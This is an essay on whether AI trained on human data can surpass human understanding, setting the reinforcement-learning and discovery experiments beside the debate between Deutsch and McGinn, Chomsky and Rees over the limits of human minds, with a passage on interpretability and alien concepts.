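Models trained with reinforcement learning did clearly better than the original models when each had one attempt. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the original models overtook them. On a problem set called Minerva, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percent more problems in 128 attempts than the version trained with reinforcement learning. Another trained model started nearly 30 percent ahead of its original but ended up behind.

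To see how this can happen, suppose the original model solves each of two problems 1 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning raises its success rate on the first to 50 percent, but makes its attempts so similar that it never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 1 percent to 25 percent. But given 1,024 attempts at each problem, the original model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only the first.

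A model can reach some right answers by guessing if it makes enough attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the working by hand for the hardest problems that the models solved in one set. The original model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one correct chain of reasoning. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning, as then practised, made models better at finding solutions but did not give them new ways to reason. Training a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one did add new ways, but that method again relies on a teacher.

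Other researchers answered that reinforcement learning needs longer training, and Yue and colleagues had already suggested larger-scale training and better exploration as remedies. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, against Yue and colleagues, that a curriculum can take a model beyond what the original could do. The order of problems might matter because a model that never solves a problem scores zero on every attempt, which leaves the training nothing to reinforce. Practice on easier problems can help the model solve harder ones occasionally, and training can then reinforce those successes.

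Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a solution to be "already in" a model. Yue and colleagues note that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, which is why they stress that a few hundred or a thousand were enough in their tests. But those tests used school and competition problems, and a long proof can take far more attempts. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 90 percent of the time. It will complete the whole proof less than once in $10^{45}$ attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 99.9 percent, the model will complete the proof more than a third of the time, even though no single step is new to it.

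Under the bound argument, this is still only a gain in speed. But Yue and colleagues' result does not support the origin premise either. The ceiling they found was the original model's ability, not human ability, and a model that learned by predicting text might already contain methods that none of the text's writers had. Outsiders also cannot easily repeat the comparison on the models behind the recent mathematical results, because it requires the versions from before reinforcement learning, which the leading companies do not release.

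### Learning from new data

A machine that runs an experiment, or reads the results of one, can learn something that was not in the text people gave it. The data-processing inequality does not rule this out, because the results are new data. But the machine still has to work out what the data means. Brahe recorded the positions of Mars for years without discovering that its orbit is an ellipse, which Kepler later worked out from those records.

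Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained two language models on scientific data and tested whether they could find results that were not in it. In one task, a model had to name the exact formula of a material from its chemical elements, its properties and a description of its crystal structure. The models learned from the November 2024 version of a public database and were tested on formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version. In the other task, a model had to find the one change to a 200-letter stretch of DNA that would produce a given pattern of activity in three cell types. The models found some of the right answers in both tasks.

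Training on things that occurred only once in the data helped most. An old result in statistics explains why. If a fifth of the butterflies in a collector's net belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about a fifth. Likewise, when a dataset is full of things that occur only once, much remains to be found, and a model that learns to reflect the data accurately will put more probability on things it has not seen. Uzunoglu and colleagues varied the share of these single examples from none to all, and the number of discoveries rose steadily in both fields.

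False answers rose too when the test material came from the same version of the database as the training material. Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because a model can make discoveries only by guessing beyond its training data. If half of the plausible guesses in some area are true, a model should produce about one falsehood for each discovery. Checking is needed to separate the two, so it matters as much in the laboratory as in mathematics. The ability also carried over poorly between subjects. Training on DNA alone did little to improve a model's guesses about materials.

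The models found formulas that were missing from their training data, but that is far from developing new chemical concepts. People already had the concepts of element, crystal and compound, and they had added every test formula to the database by September 2025.

### Models that stop at a date

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a much harder test, which is to train a model only on text from before 1911 and see whether it can arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success would be strong evidence against Zahavy's view that language models cannot come up with the starting assumptions of a new theory.

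*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that modern models did not produce convincing period writing when told to pretend that they were in a past year, such as 1911. Further training on old text helped, but human readers could still tell the results from real period writing. Only a model trained entirely on old text was free of later ideas, and the one in that experiment was too small to write very well.

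Several groups have since built larger models of this kind. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion weights trained on English text published before 1931. They propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter, the photocopier and Turing's theoretical computing machine, but do not report doing so. They did test whether the models could write short programs in Python, a language created decades after the cutoff, given a few examples and 100 attempts at each problem. The models did far worse than similar ones trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, a model was given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder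 by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

The writer Robin Sloan asked talkie a more ambitious question, whether electric circuits might correspond to the logic of George Boole. Claude Shannon made this connection in 1937, and engineers have used it to design digital circuits ever since. Talkie's answer was that logic had nothing to do with electricity. Sloan did not think this was a fair test, because talkie has no training in the long chains of reasoning that newer models use. Shannon had also spent time working on a machine full of relays before he saw the connection.

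Keeping later knowledge out is also difficult. Scanned books can carry the wrong date or include a modern introduction, and talkie had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for such leaks by asking models about 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. A model that can recall events from after its cutoff must have been trained on later text. If such a model ever produces general relativity, sceptics will reasonably ask whether its training data included a page from a later textbook.

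Researchers can also compare how ordinary models do on material from before and after their training data ends. *InquiTree* (2026) did this with research problems taken from scientific papers. All but one of the models did worse on the later papers, and *InquiTree* concludes that they still depend heavily on what was in their training data. The drop is a good reason to distrust scores on older papers, but it is weaker evidence of a ceiling, because a model that does worse on unfamiliar problems may still solve many of them.

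So far, no model has remade a great discovery in these tests, and the models with the cleanest cutoffs are too weak for their failures to mean much. The unit-distance disproof is better evidence, because the proof did not yet exist and so could not have leaked to the model. Tests against the past can also use only discoveries that people made, so even a perfect score would leave open whether a machine could understand something people cannot.

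### What passing one's teachers proves

A ceiling on performance is no longer a serious possibility. An AI trained only to imitate people can outperform them, and one that searches for answers and has a reliable way to check them can find things that no person has found.

None of this shows that people could not follow the results. In July 2026, for example, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when certain equations can be run backwards. Mathematicians had looked for a proof or a counterexample since 1939. Checking the counterexample takes only algebra, so people could confirm almost at once that the conjecture was false. Understanding why it fails may take them longer, but an AI finding the counterexample first is no evidence that they never will. Showing that would take an argument about the limits of human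 minds, not just an example of an AI outperforming the people it learned from.

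## The case that people can understand anything that can be explained

David Deutsch thinks that no argument for limits on human understanding can succeed. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he claims that people can explain anything that can be explained. He uses "explanation" to mean an account of what exists, what it does and why, so a table that correctly predicts the tides is not an explanation. He claims that nothing about human minds puts any explanation out of reach, though people may never find them all.

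### Deutsch's dilemma

Deutsch is replying to Martin Rees's suggestion that parts of reality may lie beyond human brains. If the problem is that brains are too slow or have too little memory, Deutsch says, tools can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. Hardly anyone can multiply two twenty-digit numbers in their head, but a patient child can do it on paper. Deutsch quotes a remark he credits to Einstein: "My pencil and I are more clever than I." On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel doubted that people can expand their memory and speed so easily. The answer depends largely on whether written notes can do what memory in the head does.

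Deutsch rejects the idea that a difference in quality could let superhuman minds understand things that people never could, whatever tools people had. He calls this "just another claim that the world is not explicable" and says it is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". He adds that anyone willing to believe in a realm beyond human understanding might as well have kept the myth of Persephone.

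In the Greek myth of Persephone, winter comes because she must spend part of each year in the underworld while her mother, the goddess of the harvest, grieves. Deutsch objects that the myth is too easy to change. The Greeks could have replaced the grief with a quarrel between two other gods, and the story would have fitted the seasons just as well. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis can't be changed in this way. Unlike the myth, it also implies that Australia has its summer during Europe's winter. Deutsch thinks the idea of a realm that only superhumans can explain has the myth's fault in a worse form, because people could invoke it to account for anything they had failed to understand.

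### One machine that can imitate any other

Deutsch takes his model for human minds from computing. A music box plays only the tunes on its cylinder, and an adding machine only adds. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple kind of machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. A different table makes a different machine, so it might seem that each job needs its own. Turing showed that one of these machines can do the work of all the others. It reads a description of another machine's table from its tape, then reads that machine's input, and carries out the table's rules one at a time. If $U$ is the universal machine and $\langle M\rangle$ is the description of some machine $M$, then for any input $x$

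$$U(\langle M\rangle, x) = M(x).$$

The universal machine may take far longer than $M$ would, and it needs enough tape, but it can compute anything that any other machine of this kind can. Deutsch extended the idea to quantum physics with a universal quantum computer. In a Physics Today review of Deutsch's book, Howard Barnum (2012) counts that work among Deutsch's "major and lasting contributions to science".

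A machine can be surprisingly simple and still be universal. Finzi and colleagues used rows of cells that follow eight-bit rules. One such rule, rule 15, only shifts the pattern sideways and swaps on for off, however long it runs. Rule 110 is also eight bits long, but it can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can, given a long enough row and the right starting pattern. Making a universal system more complicated may make it faster or easier to use, but it doesn't let the system compute anything new.

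Deutsch finds the same pattern outside computing, and calls it a jump to universality. A script with one sign per word can represent only the words it has signs for, while an alphabet can represent every word in the language, including words nobody has coined yet. The people who developed alphabets may only have wanted an easier way to write the words they had. Deutsch thinks human minds made a similar jump. A review of the book on the Fourmilab website compares the arrival of the human brain to "a phase transition", a sudden change of state like water turning to ice.

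His reasons for thinking that minds crossed the line all at once are weaker than his confidence might suggest. He argues that thinking must involve some sort of universality, because a machine that could think about only one subject would not really be thinking. He adds that the general abilities seem to have arrived in people together. He knows of no plausible argument that these abilities come at separate levels, or that a mind could have one without the rest, so he "tentatively" assumes that neither is true. In the same passage, he says it is conceivable that other levels exist.

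Human history gives the assumption some support. Stone Age foragers had no need for astrophysics, yet their descendants, with much the same brains, worked out why stars shine. Human understanding clearly extends far beyond the problems that shaped it, but this doesn't show that it extends to everything.

A person who carried out every step of another mind's computation might still not understand what that mind understood. An ordinary laptop is a universal computer, apart from its finite memory, yet by Deutsch's own account it explains nothing. So being a universal computer isn't enough to make people universal explainers. Deutsch thinks people also have a program that creates explanations, and he admits that nobody knows how it works.

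### What universality does to the bound argument

Deutsch's claim does not depend on the AI being built from human ideas, so it would also apply to an AI that had never read anything by humans and had worked out its own mathematics from scratch. In his view, a machine that could really think would be a person with more speed and memory, and there is no higher kind of mind.

In 2011 Deutsch wrote that a program could get steadily better at imitating people without getting any closer to thinking, because thinking requires universality, which doesn't come in degrees. On this view, the conclusion of the bound argument holds for both chatbots and true AIs, but for different reasons. A chatbot can't understand more than people because it explains nothing and so understands nothing, while a true AI can't because people can understand anything that can be explained.

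This makes the theory hard to test with results from AI. A result that people can follow is consistent with the theory, and if they can't follow it, a defender can reply that the machine produced only an output, not an explanation. That reply may sometimes be correct, but if defenders can always use it, no result could count against the theory. They need some sign that a machine is explaining something, and that sign can't depend on whether people can follow the result.

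Deutsch would find it hardest to dismiss what machines have done in mathematics. Collins could set aside AI's successes there because he treats mathematics, unlike frontier science, as a closed domain. But Deutsch told the investor Naval Ravikant that mathematics differs from other fields only in its subject matter, necessary truth, and that people make discoveries in it by conjecture, as they do in physics or psychology. If a machine also made its mathematical discoveries by conjecture, then by this account it was doing the same kind of thing as a physicist. Deutsch could answer that he was talking about human minds, and that a machine might find a proof some other way. He would then have to explain what that way was and why it could reach results that decades of human conjecture had missed.

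### A machine that can tell its story

In September 2025 Deutsch accepted a sign of this sort. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was collecting an award at the Berlin headquarters of the publisher Axel Springer. According to TelecomLive's *'Would that be enough to convince you'*, his host, Mathias Döpfner, asked him about his favourite book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, and then surprised him by putting Deutsch, its author, on a live link from Oxford.

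Altman asked Deutsch to suppose that a future model, GPT-8, had figured out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would combine gravity with quantum physics. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if…* quotes him as saying the model "could tell you its story of how it did it", including which problems it had been thinking about and why it had chosen quantum gravity, though its output would still look like a language model's. Altman asked whether this would show that the model had general intelligence of the human kind. "I think it would, yes," Deutsch replied, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

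The story matters to Deutsch at least as much as the physics. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes his reason, which is that people know other people are general intelligences "by telling their story". He says human thinking consists mainly in choosing motivations, whereas a program that turns prompts into output is given its motivations. A correct theory of quantum gravity produced on request would therefore not be enough to show general intelligence.

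Deutsch conceded that a system that looked exactly like a language model might turn out to be a universal explainer, so his objection to chatbots can't be that they learned from human text. People learn from human text too. He cares whether the system finds its own problems and guesses at its own answers.

Windows Central objects that a model could solve quantum gravity without mastering a wide range of other subjects. Deutsch would probably reply that few physicists have mastered such a range either, and that if minds have the ability to explain either completely or not at all, one deep explanation is enough to show that a mind has it. The objection is stronger for anyone who doubts that the ability is all or nothing, because a machine might then be able to explain things only in physics.

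The story itself is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because language models are trained on many scientists' memoirs. A model could write a moving account of a long struggle with quantum gravity regardless of what had happened inside it. Scientists' recollections can also mislead, but scientists did live through the work they describe.

The mathematical results of 2026 resemble the first half of Altman's test without the second. Levent Alpöge announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, and others had verified it by the next morning in London (Roytburg 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*). In November he released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as about 17 million lines of code (Yates 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). De Toffoli and Duede complain in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that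 AI proofs of this kind give people no insight. Both problems were famous long before any model worked on them, so the models did not need to find a problem worth solving. Deutsch does not seem to have commented publicly on that autumn's results, but they would probably fall short of the standard he accepted in his exchange with Altman.

### Explanatory Optimism and alien concepts

To check a machine's description of itself, someone would have to look inside the machine. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to do this by studying a trained neural network much as biologists study an organism, to work out which internal patterns produce its behaviour and how. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that all of this work rests on an assumption very close to Deutsch's.

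They distinguish between an explanation that is faithful to a network's behaviour and one that is faithful to what happens inside it. Suppose one pupil knows by heart that 12 times 15 is 180, and another works it out. "The pupil multiplied the numbers" predicts both pupils' answers equally well, but it describes what happened inside only the second pupil. A story about discovering quantum gravity would have to be faithful in the second, more demanding sense to pass the test that Deutsch accepted.

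Such explanations are of use to people only if people can understand the concepts in them. Let $C_M$ be the set of concepts the machine uses and $C_H$ the set that people already understand. If every machine concept were also a human one, people could read the machine's workings straight off. Otherwise there are leftovers, $C_M \setminus C_H$, the concepts that the machine has and people so far do not. People could learn some of these with effort or a good translation. Alien concepts are the ones they could never learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write $C_A$ for the set of these, so that

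$$C_A \subset C_M \setminus C_H.$$

A network that reads X-rays, for instance, might use the concept of a fracture, which radiologists have too. It might also respond to a faint texture in the bone that no radiologist had noticed, but that they could learn to spot from fifty labelled pictures. That concept would be new but not alien. An alien concept would be a pattern that no radiologist could learn to see, define or reason about, no matter how well or how long they were taught.

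Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is, roughly, the claim that alien concepts do not matter much. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence of a certain class. The weak form is that they can understand most of its important behaviour. Both forms allow people plenty of help, including time, concise explanations, memory devices and other tools for thinking. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the principle to Deutsch's idea and to the universality of Turing's machines. One universal computer can simulate another, and one explainer might similarly be able to understand any other in its class.

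They say they offer no arguments that the principle is true, and they invite others to prove or refute it. They do argue that interpretability research can't succeed unless at least the weak form of it is true. That is a good reason to find out whether the principle is true, but not a reason to believe it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers have found genuine algorithms inside some networks. In one well-known case, a small network had learned to add numbers that wrap round, as hours do on a clock. It represented each number as a rotation and combined the rotations using trigonometry. Nobody had taught it this method, but the researchers could recognise and explain it. Such cases show that people can sometimes recover the methods that networks learn. They are much weaker evidence of how often people can do this, because the published examples are largely the ones researchers managed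 to decipher.

The principle also depends on an undefined term. It applies to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for later work to define. If the class contains only minds whose knowledge people can grasp, the principle is true by definition and therefore uninformative. If it contains every mind that can explain anything, the principle restates Deutsch's claim. A more interesting version would define a class of machines without referring to what people can understand, perhaps by how the machines are built, and then show that people belong in it.

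Even then, interpretability researchers need less than the bound argument does. Someone checking an AI system for hidden dangers would be delighted to understand 95 percent of its important behaviour, and the weak principle implies that something like this is possible. But a single exception would defeat the bound argument, and even the strong principle doesn't rule one out. It could be true of a machine that had one concept people could not understand, as long as the concept made no important difference to what the machine did.

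### Is a limit on human understanding supernatural?

Rees did not suggest that anything lacks an explanation, only that people might be unable to grasp some explanations. It helps to write the difference out. Let $E(m,t)$ mean that a mind $m$ can explain a truth $t$, where $m$ may be any possible mind. To say that the world is explicable is to say that every truth has some mind that can explain it:

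$$\forall t\,\exists m\; E(m,t).$$

To say that people have a limit is to say that some mind can explain a truth that people can't:

$$\exists t\,\big[\exists m\,E(m,t)\;\wedge\;\neg E(\text{people},t)\big].$$

Both statements can be true at once. Deutsch gets a contradiction only by adding that people can explain whatever any mind can explain. That is the claim he set out to defend, so this half of the dilemma is circular as a proof.

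Chimpanzees will never learn trigonometry, but nobody thinks that this makes trigonometry supernatural or the world inexplicable. Their brains are physical objects that can do some things and not others. Human brains could also have a limit without anything supernatural being involved. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Deutsch told the science journalist John Horgan that there are no insuperable obstacles to creating knowledge "other than laws of physics", but a limit that came from how brains are built would not break any of those laws.

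Deutsch answers that chimpanzees are the wrong comparison because they do not create explanations at all. The Deep Dish, a blog that reviewed his book, summarizes his view of this ability as "something you either have or you don't". This answer is consistent, but it depends entirely on there being a single jump from explaining nothing to being able to explain everything. If there is, a limit partway up would be strange and would need some special cause, but if explaining comes in kinds or levels, we should expect such a limit. Deutsch only tentatively assumed that it does not come in levels, so the dilemma can be no stronger than that assumption.

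A defender could also define "people" more broadly. The Fourmilab review includes "our own intellectually transcendent descendents" among the tools that people might build to explain everything. If their understanding counts as ours, then people can understand whatever their cleverest successors do, but only in the weak sense that a parent who never got past long division understands calculus because their daughter does.

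Part of the trouble is that "explicable" sounds like a property a truth has regardless of who is trying to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, though sympathetic to Deutsch, hold that the best explanation of something depends on the concepts its recipient already has. If an explanation has to be an explanation to somebody, Deutsch needs a further argument to show that people can understand every explanation, though it doesn't follow that some are beyond them.

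### Who has to prove what

Deutsch's charge works better as a rule of method than as a proof. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people can never prove a scientific theory, only compare it with its rivals and keep whichever best survives criticism. Someone who says that some truths may be beyond human minds hasn't said where the limit is or what causes it. That theory is too vague to criticise, and it gives people an excuse to stop working on hard problems. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte said that people would never learn what stars are made of. Within about 25 years, chemists and physicists were identifying elements in the Sun from its light.

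By this standard, Rees's "it could be" is not a rival theory, and Deutsch is entitled to set it aside. But not believing in a limit is different from believing there is none, and Deutsch's own claim covers every explanation that any mind could ever have. Turing could prove his result because he had an exact definition of a computing machine. There is no comparable definition of an explainer, so Deutsch's claim is not yet precise enough to prove. The long list of things people have come to understand can't settle the matter either, because it would contain only things people can understand, whatever their limits were.

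People could have evidence of an alien concept even if nobody could say what the concept was. Someone who can't tell red from green, for example, can still establish that other people can. They can label the backs of a red card and a green card that look the same to them, shuffle the cards and repeatedly ask a friend which is which. If the friend keeps getting it right, they have excellent evidence of a difference that they can't see.

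An experiment on alien concepts could work in a similar way. Suppose one AI system taught an idea to a second, separately built system, which could then solve new problems that it had failed to solve before and explain its solutions to a third. Suppose too that capable people studied the same idea for years, with the best lessons and tools anyone could devise, and never got better at the problems. This would not prove the idea was alien, because somebody might later think of a better lesson. It would still be evidence that the idea was alien, and the myth of Persephone never had evidence of this kind.

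But Deutsch has a good reply to the example of the cards. A colour-blind person can't see the difference between red and green but can understand it, down to the wavelengths of the light and the cells in the eye that respond to them. A critic of Deutsch therefore needs an example of an explanation people can't understand, rather than something they can't perceive. Ideally, the critic would offer a definite theory of which ideas human brains can't form and what about those brains prevents it. Colin McGinn and the linguist Noam Chomsky have both tried to provide one.

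## The case that human minds have limits another mind might lack

Colin McGinn's example is consciousness. Nobody can say how nerve cells give rise to the experience of seeing yellow. In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn argued that the full explanation is ordinary science, but that human minds can never form the concepts it needs.

McGinn defines cognitive closure relative to a kind of mind. A type of mind $M$ is closed to a property $P$ if and only if its ways of forming concepts "cannot extend to a grasp of P". It is closed to a theory if they cannot extend to understanding it. Monkeys, for example, are closed to the property of being an electron, even though their bodies contain electrons. Closure is a fact about the mind rather than the property, so Deutsch's charge of appealing to the supernatural does not apply to McGinn.

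McGinn also imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It could notice that gas in a sealed container pushes harder on the walls as it warms up, and wonder why. But it could never find the answer, which involves molecules too small to perceive. McGinn thinks people are in this position when they ask how brains produce experience.

### Why consciousness might be closed to people

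McGinn argues that people can't find the property of the brain that explains consciousness by examining either their own experience or brains. Introspection lets people notice a pain but not how it depends on nerves. People also seem able to form concepts only of the kinds of experience they have. A full theory would explain how a bat's brain produces whatever the bat experiences when it navigates by echoes, so understanding the theory would require grasping an experience that people can't conceive of.

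McGinn thinks we can't find $P$ by looking at brains, because the senses present things laid out in space, and no arrangement of things in space seems to explain why there is any experience. He thinks inference from what we observe won't lead to $P$ either. Scientists infer things they can't see, he argues, by extending what they can see, as when they picture a molecule as a very small object. He adds that explaining physical observations never requires anything beyond more physical properties.

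If McGinn is right, greater intelligence would not help. He says our descendants could have much larger frontal lobes and still fail, as long as they formed their concepts from perception and introspection. The missing theory might even be simple. This would be purely a limit on capacity, so thinking faster or for longer would not remove it.

The argument depends heavily on what people find imaginable now. In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a scathing review of McGinn's book on the subject, Dennett (1991) counted seven uses of "seem" in two crucial pages. The history of physics also counts against the claim that scientists can only extend what they see. Physicists came to explain magnetism with fields, which are not small versions of anything visible. Dennett adds that McGinn thinks a solution would need a concept that belongs neither to introspection nor to the physical hardware, but does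 not notice that computer science already has such concepts. For example, someone who examined a computer chip under a microscope would not find a spelling checker. McGinn could reply that software explains what a system does, not why it feels like anything. That may be so, but it does not rule out some other new concept that could do better.

### Problems and mysteries

Noam Chomsky makes the more general claim that human minds are equipped to answer some questions, which he calls problems, but will never answer others, which he calls mysteries. Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, calls the existence of mysteries a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. The genes that enable a human embryo to grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings. Without such constraints, it would become a shapeless blob. Chomsky expects that whatever enables a mind to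 understand some things likewise prevents it from understanding others.

Chomsky's example is a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers, such as turning right at the second, third, fifth and seventh forks, and so on. Rats never learn such a maze, however long they train, because they lack the concept of a prime. Chomsky suggests that an intelligence with a different structure might regard our mysteries as simple problems and wonder why we can't solve them.

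Chomsky also answers Deutsch's claim that progress in explanation has no bounds. He accepts that the search for better explanations may be infinite, but says that "infinite is of course not the same as limitless". For example, there are infinitely many English sentences, but none of them is a Greek sentence. Likewise, people could keep finding new explanations forever and never reach some that another mind could find.

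This is a good reply to anyone who infers from unlimited progress that people can understand everything. The biological argument is less conclusive. People can't grow wings, but they can build aircraft, and Chomsky himself notes that instruments can sometimes match the navigation of ants and bees. His truism shows that human minds start with a particular structure, but not whether people can build the concepts they were not born with.

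Chomsky's best historical evidence is gravity. Galileo and his contemporaries thought they understood something only if a skilled craftsman could in principle build a machine that worked the same way, with parts that pushed on each other. In Newton's theory, the Sun pulls on the Earth across empty space, which Newton himself called a great absurdity. He looked for a better explanation all his life, but later physicists got used to the idea. Chomsky argues that scientists had lowered their aims, from understanding the world to having theories that people can understand.

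But physicists later made some progress on Newton's worry. In Einstein's theory, the Sun curves the space and time around it, and changes in that curvature spread outwards at a finite speed, so gravity does not act instantly across empty space. Galileo would probably not have accepted this explanation because it has no parts that push, but it is hard to see why an explanation should need them.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought limits would apply to any mind, whether or not it had evolved. In *Modularity of Mind* (1983), he used the term "epistemic boundedness" for the idea that a mind's structure restricts the problems it can solve. A finite mind must have some structure, and that structure determines what it can represent. An AI would therefore have limits too, though perhaps not the same ones as people. *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) points out that a mind might be bounded without lacking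 any concepts, for example because of the hardware that runs it.

### The argument from evolution

Martin Rees, whom Deutsch was answering, argues by comparing people with other animals. In *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding* (2014), he suggests that parts of reality may be beyond us "just as Euclidean geometry is beyond non-human primates". In *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits* (Confluence), he adds that we may be unaware of the concepts we are missing, as a monkey is unaware of Darwinism. He guesses that people will meet such limits when they try to understand very complex things, such as their own brains, or when the mathematics of space and time becomes too hard.

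The argument behind the comparison has roughly these steps.

1. Natural selection shaped human brains to help our ancestors survive and reproduce.
2. Brains are costly, and selection does not pay for abilities that bring no such benefit.
3. So nothing guarantees that human brains can form every concept a full account of the world would need.
4. Every other species seems unable to form some concepts that people have.
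5. So people are probably unable to form some concepts too.

Steps 1 to 3 remove the guarantee that human minds can form every concept. They do not show that any particular concept is missing, because an ability that evolved for one purpose can serve many others. The positive conclusion comes from the move from step 4 to step 5, which generalises from other species to ours and is only as strong as the resemblance between us and them.

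In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) show how such an induction can fail. Like Deutsch, they compare human minds to universal computers, which can do far more than the looms and adding machines they descend from. They also imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens could have wrongly concluded that humans would never understand curved space or quantum physics, because people had evolved among slow, medium-sized objects in weak gravity.

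Their story is a good warning against confident predictions of failure. It does not show that every such prediction would be wrong, since the aliens might also have named some topics that people will never understand.

### What language changes

Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, argues that we can't infer human limits from those of monkeys, which have no writing, mathematics or universities. Language lets each human brain benefit from the work of all the others, and people today easily understand ideas that nobody in their grandparents' generation could have thought of. Dennett therefore thinks that language shifts the burden of proof to those who say human minds have such limits. He calls the argument from other species "pseudo-biological" because it ignores the biological detail that matters most.

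Rees had already accepted much of this. In an essay that Gizmodo quotes, he says that self-awareness and language were "a qualitative leap" that led to science and technology, but he still thinks a full understanding of consciousness might be beyond us, as Einstein's ideas would be beyond a chimpanzee. These claims are compatible, because if one leap opened up ideas that chimpanzees can't reach, another might open up ideas that people can't.

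Dennett's own account of language makes this possibility harder to dismiss. He thinks it very likely that creatures without language could not have understood anything in his lecture. Chimpanzees have no idea what language would do for them, and training has given them at most a small part of it. People could likewise lack a mental tool as important as language without being able to say what it is. This is only a possibility, but the fact that language has done so much for us doesn't rule it out.

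The induction from animals' limits to our own is weaker. Rats and monkeys can't record a thought and return to it the next day, or hand an unfinished problem to a grandchild, so their failures are a poor guide to what people can achieve over centuries. The animal comparison shows that minds can have gaps they don't notice, but it gives little evidence of how large ours are.

Dennett also objects that the monkey can't even understand the question. It "isn't baffled, not even a little bit" by electrons. People do understand questions about consciousness, as McGinn's own book demonstrates. Dennett asks for an example of a creature that definitely understands a question but could never understand the answer. He adds that Chomsky and Fodor say people can understand infinitely many sentences, and asks why people couldn't then understand the ones that best express the solution.

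Chomsky's point about Greek answers the part about sentences. Infinitely many sentences built from one set of concepts may still leave out a sentence that needs a concept outside that set. A sentence could also be a billion words long, which is too long for a person to hold in mind.

Dennett asks for a creature that can understand a question but not its answer, and one is not so hard to find, at least among individuals. According to Fermat's last theorem, no cube of a positive whole number is the sum of two other such cubes, and the same is true of every higher power. Someone who had lost the ability to form new memories might understand the question from school arithmetic, but they could never follow the proof, because it takes years of study. Dennett could reply that this person has an injury and humanity as a whole does not, or that the person lacks memory, whereas McGinn's argument requires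 a missing concept. Both replies are fair, but to make them he would have to give up the general rule that whoever can ask a question can understand the answer.

### Quantum mechanics as a test

Boudry and colleagues argue that McGinn and Chomsky conflate two ways human understanding might fail. In what Boudry and colleagues call representational closure, people can't form an accurate theory of some part of the world. In imaginative closure, people have the theory but can't find it intuitive. For example, mathematicians can count the corners and faces of a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, and work out its symmetries, but they probably can't picture one as they picture a cube.

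Rees's favourite example is the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate pattern that a few lines of code can draw but that nobody can visualise from the code. Rees is right that computing something is not the same as grasping it. Still, mathematicians have proved a good deal about the set, including that it is all in one piece, so they have been able to understand it without picturing it.

Quantum mechanics is the hardest case of a theory that people have but do not find intuitive. It predicts experiments extremely accurately, yet the physicist Richard Feynman said that nobody understands it. Part of the difficulty is that it replaces ordinary probabilities with numbers called amplitudes, which can be negative or complex. If a particle can reach a detector by two routes with amplitudes $a$ and $b$, and nothing records which route it took, the probability that it arrives is

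$$|a+b|^2.$$

If $a=\tfrac12$ and $b=-\tfrac12$, the particle arrives a quarter of the time when only one route is open, but never when both are. Nothing in everyday life prepares people for the idea that opening a second route could stop the particle from arriving.

Boudry and colleagues use quantum physics to pose a dilemma for McGinn and Chomsky. If people are closed to quantum physics, then they can have an excellent theory of something closed to them, and the same could happen with consciousness. If people aren't closed to it, then bafflement, which McGinn often appeals to, is very weak evidence of closure. McGinn had suggested that the stranger parts of quantum theory might lie just within the bounds of human understanding, so the second half of the dilemma applies to him and weakens his case.

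The theory has also become less baffling to those who use it. Students begin by trusting the mathematics, but experts can often tell that an answer is wrong before they can say why, and can estimate a result before calculating it. They use analogies with water waves and with arrows in ordinary space, and one analogy can serve as the basis for the next. Boudry and colleagues expect that people would experience any limit as a gradual increase in difficulty rather than a sudden stop.

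Physicists understand a great deal of quantum mechanics, in the sense that they can explain it and use it in new cases. But they don't agree on what a quantum state really is, and Boudry and colleagues say physicists don't even try to. People have gone much further into an unfamiliar part of nature than the argument from evolution would suggest, but they may still be where Newton was with gravity when it comes to why nature works this way.

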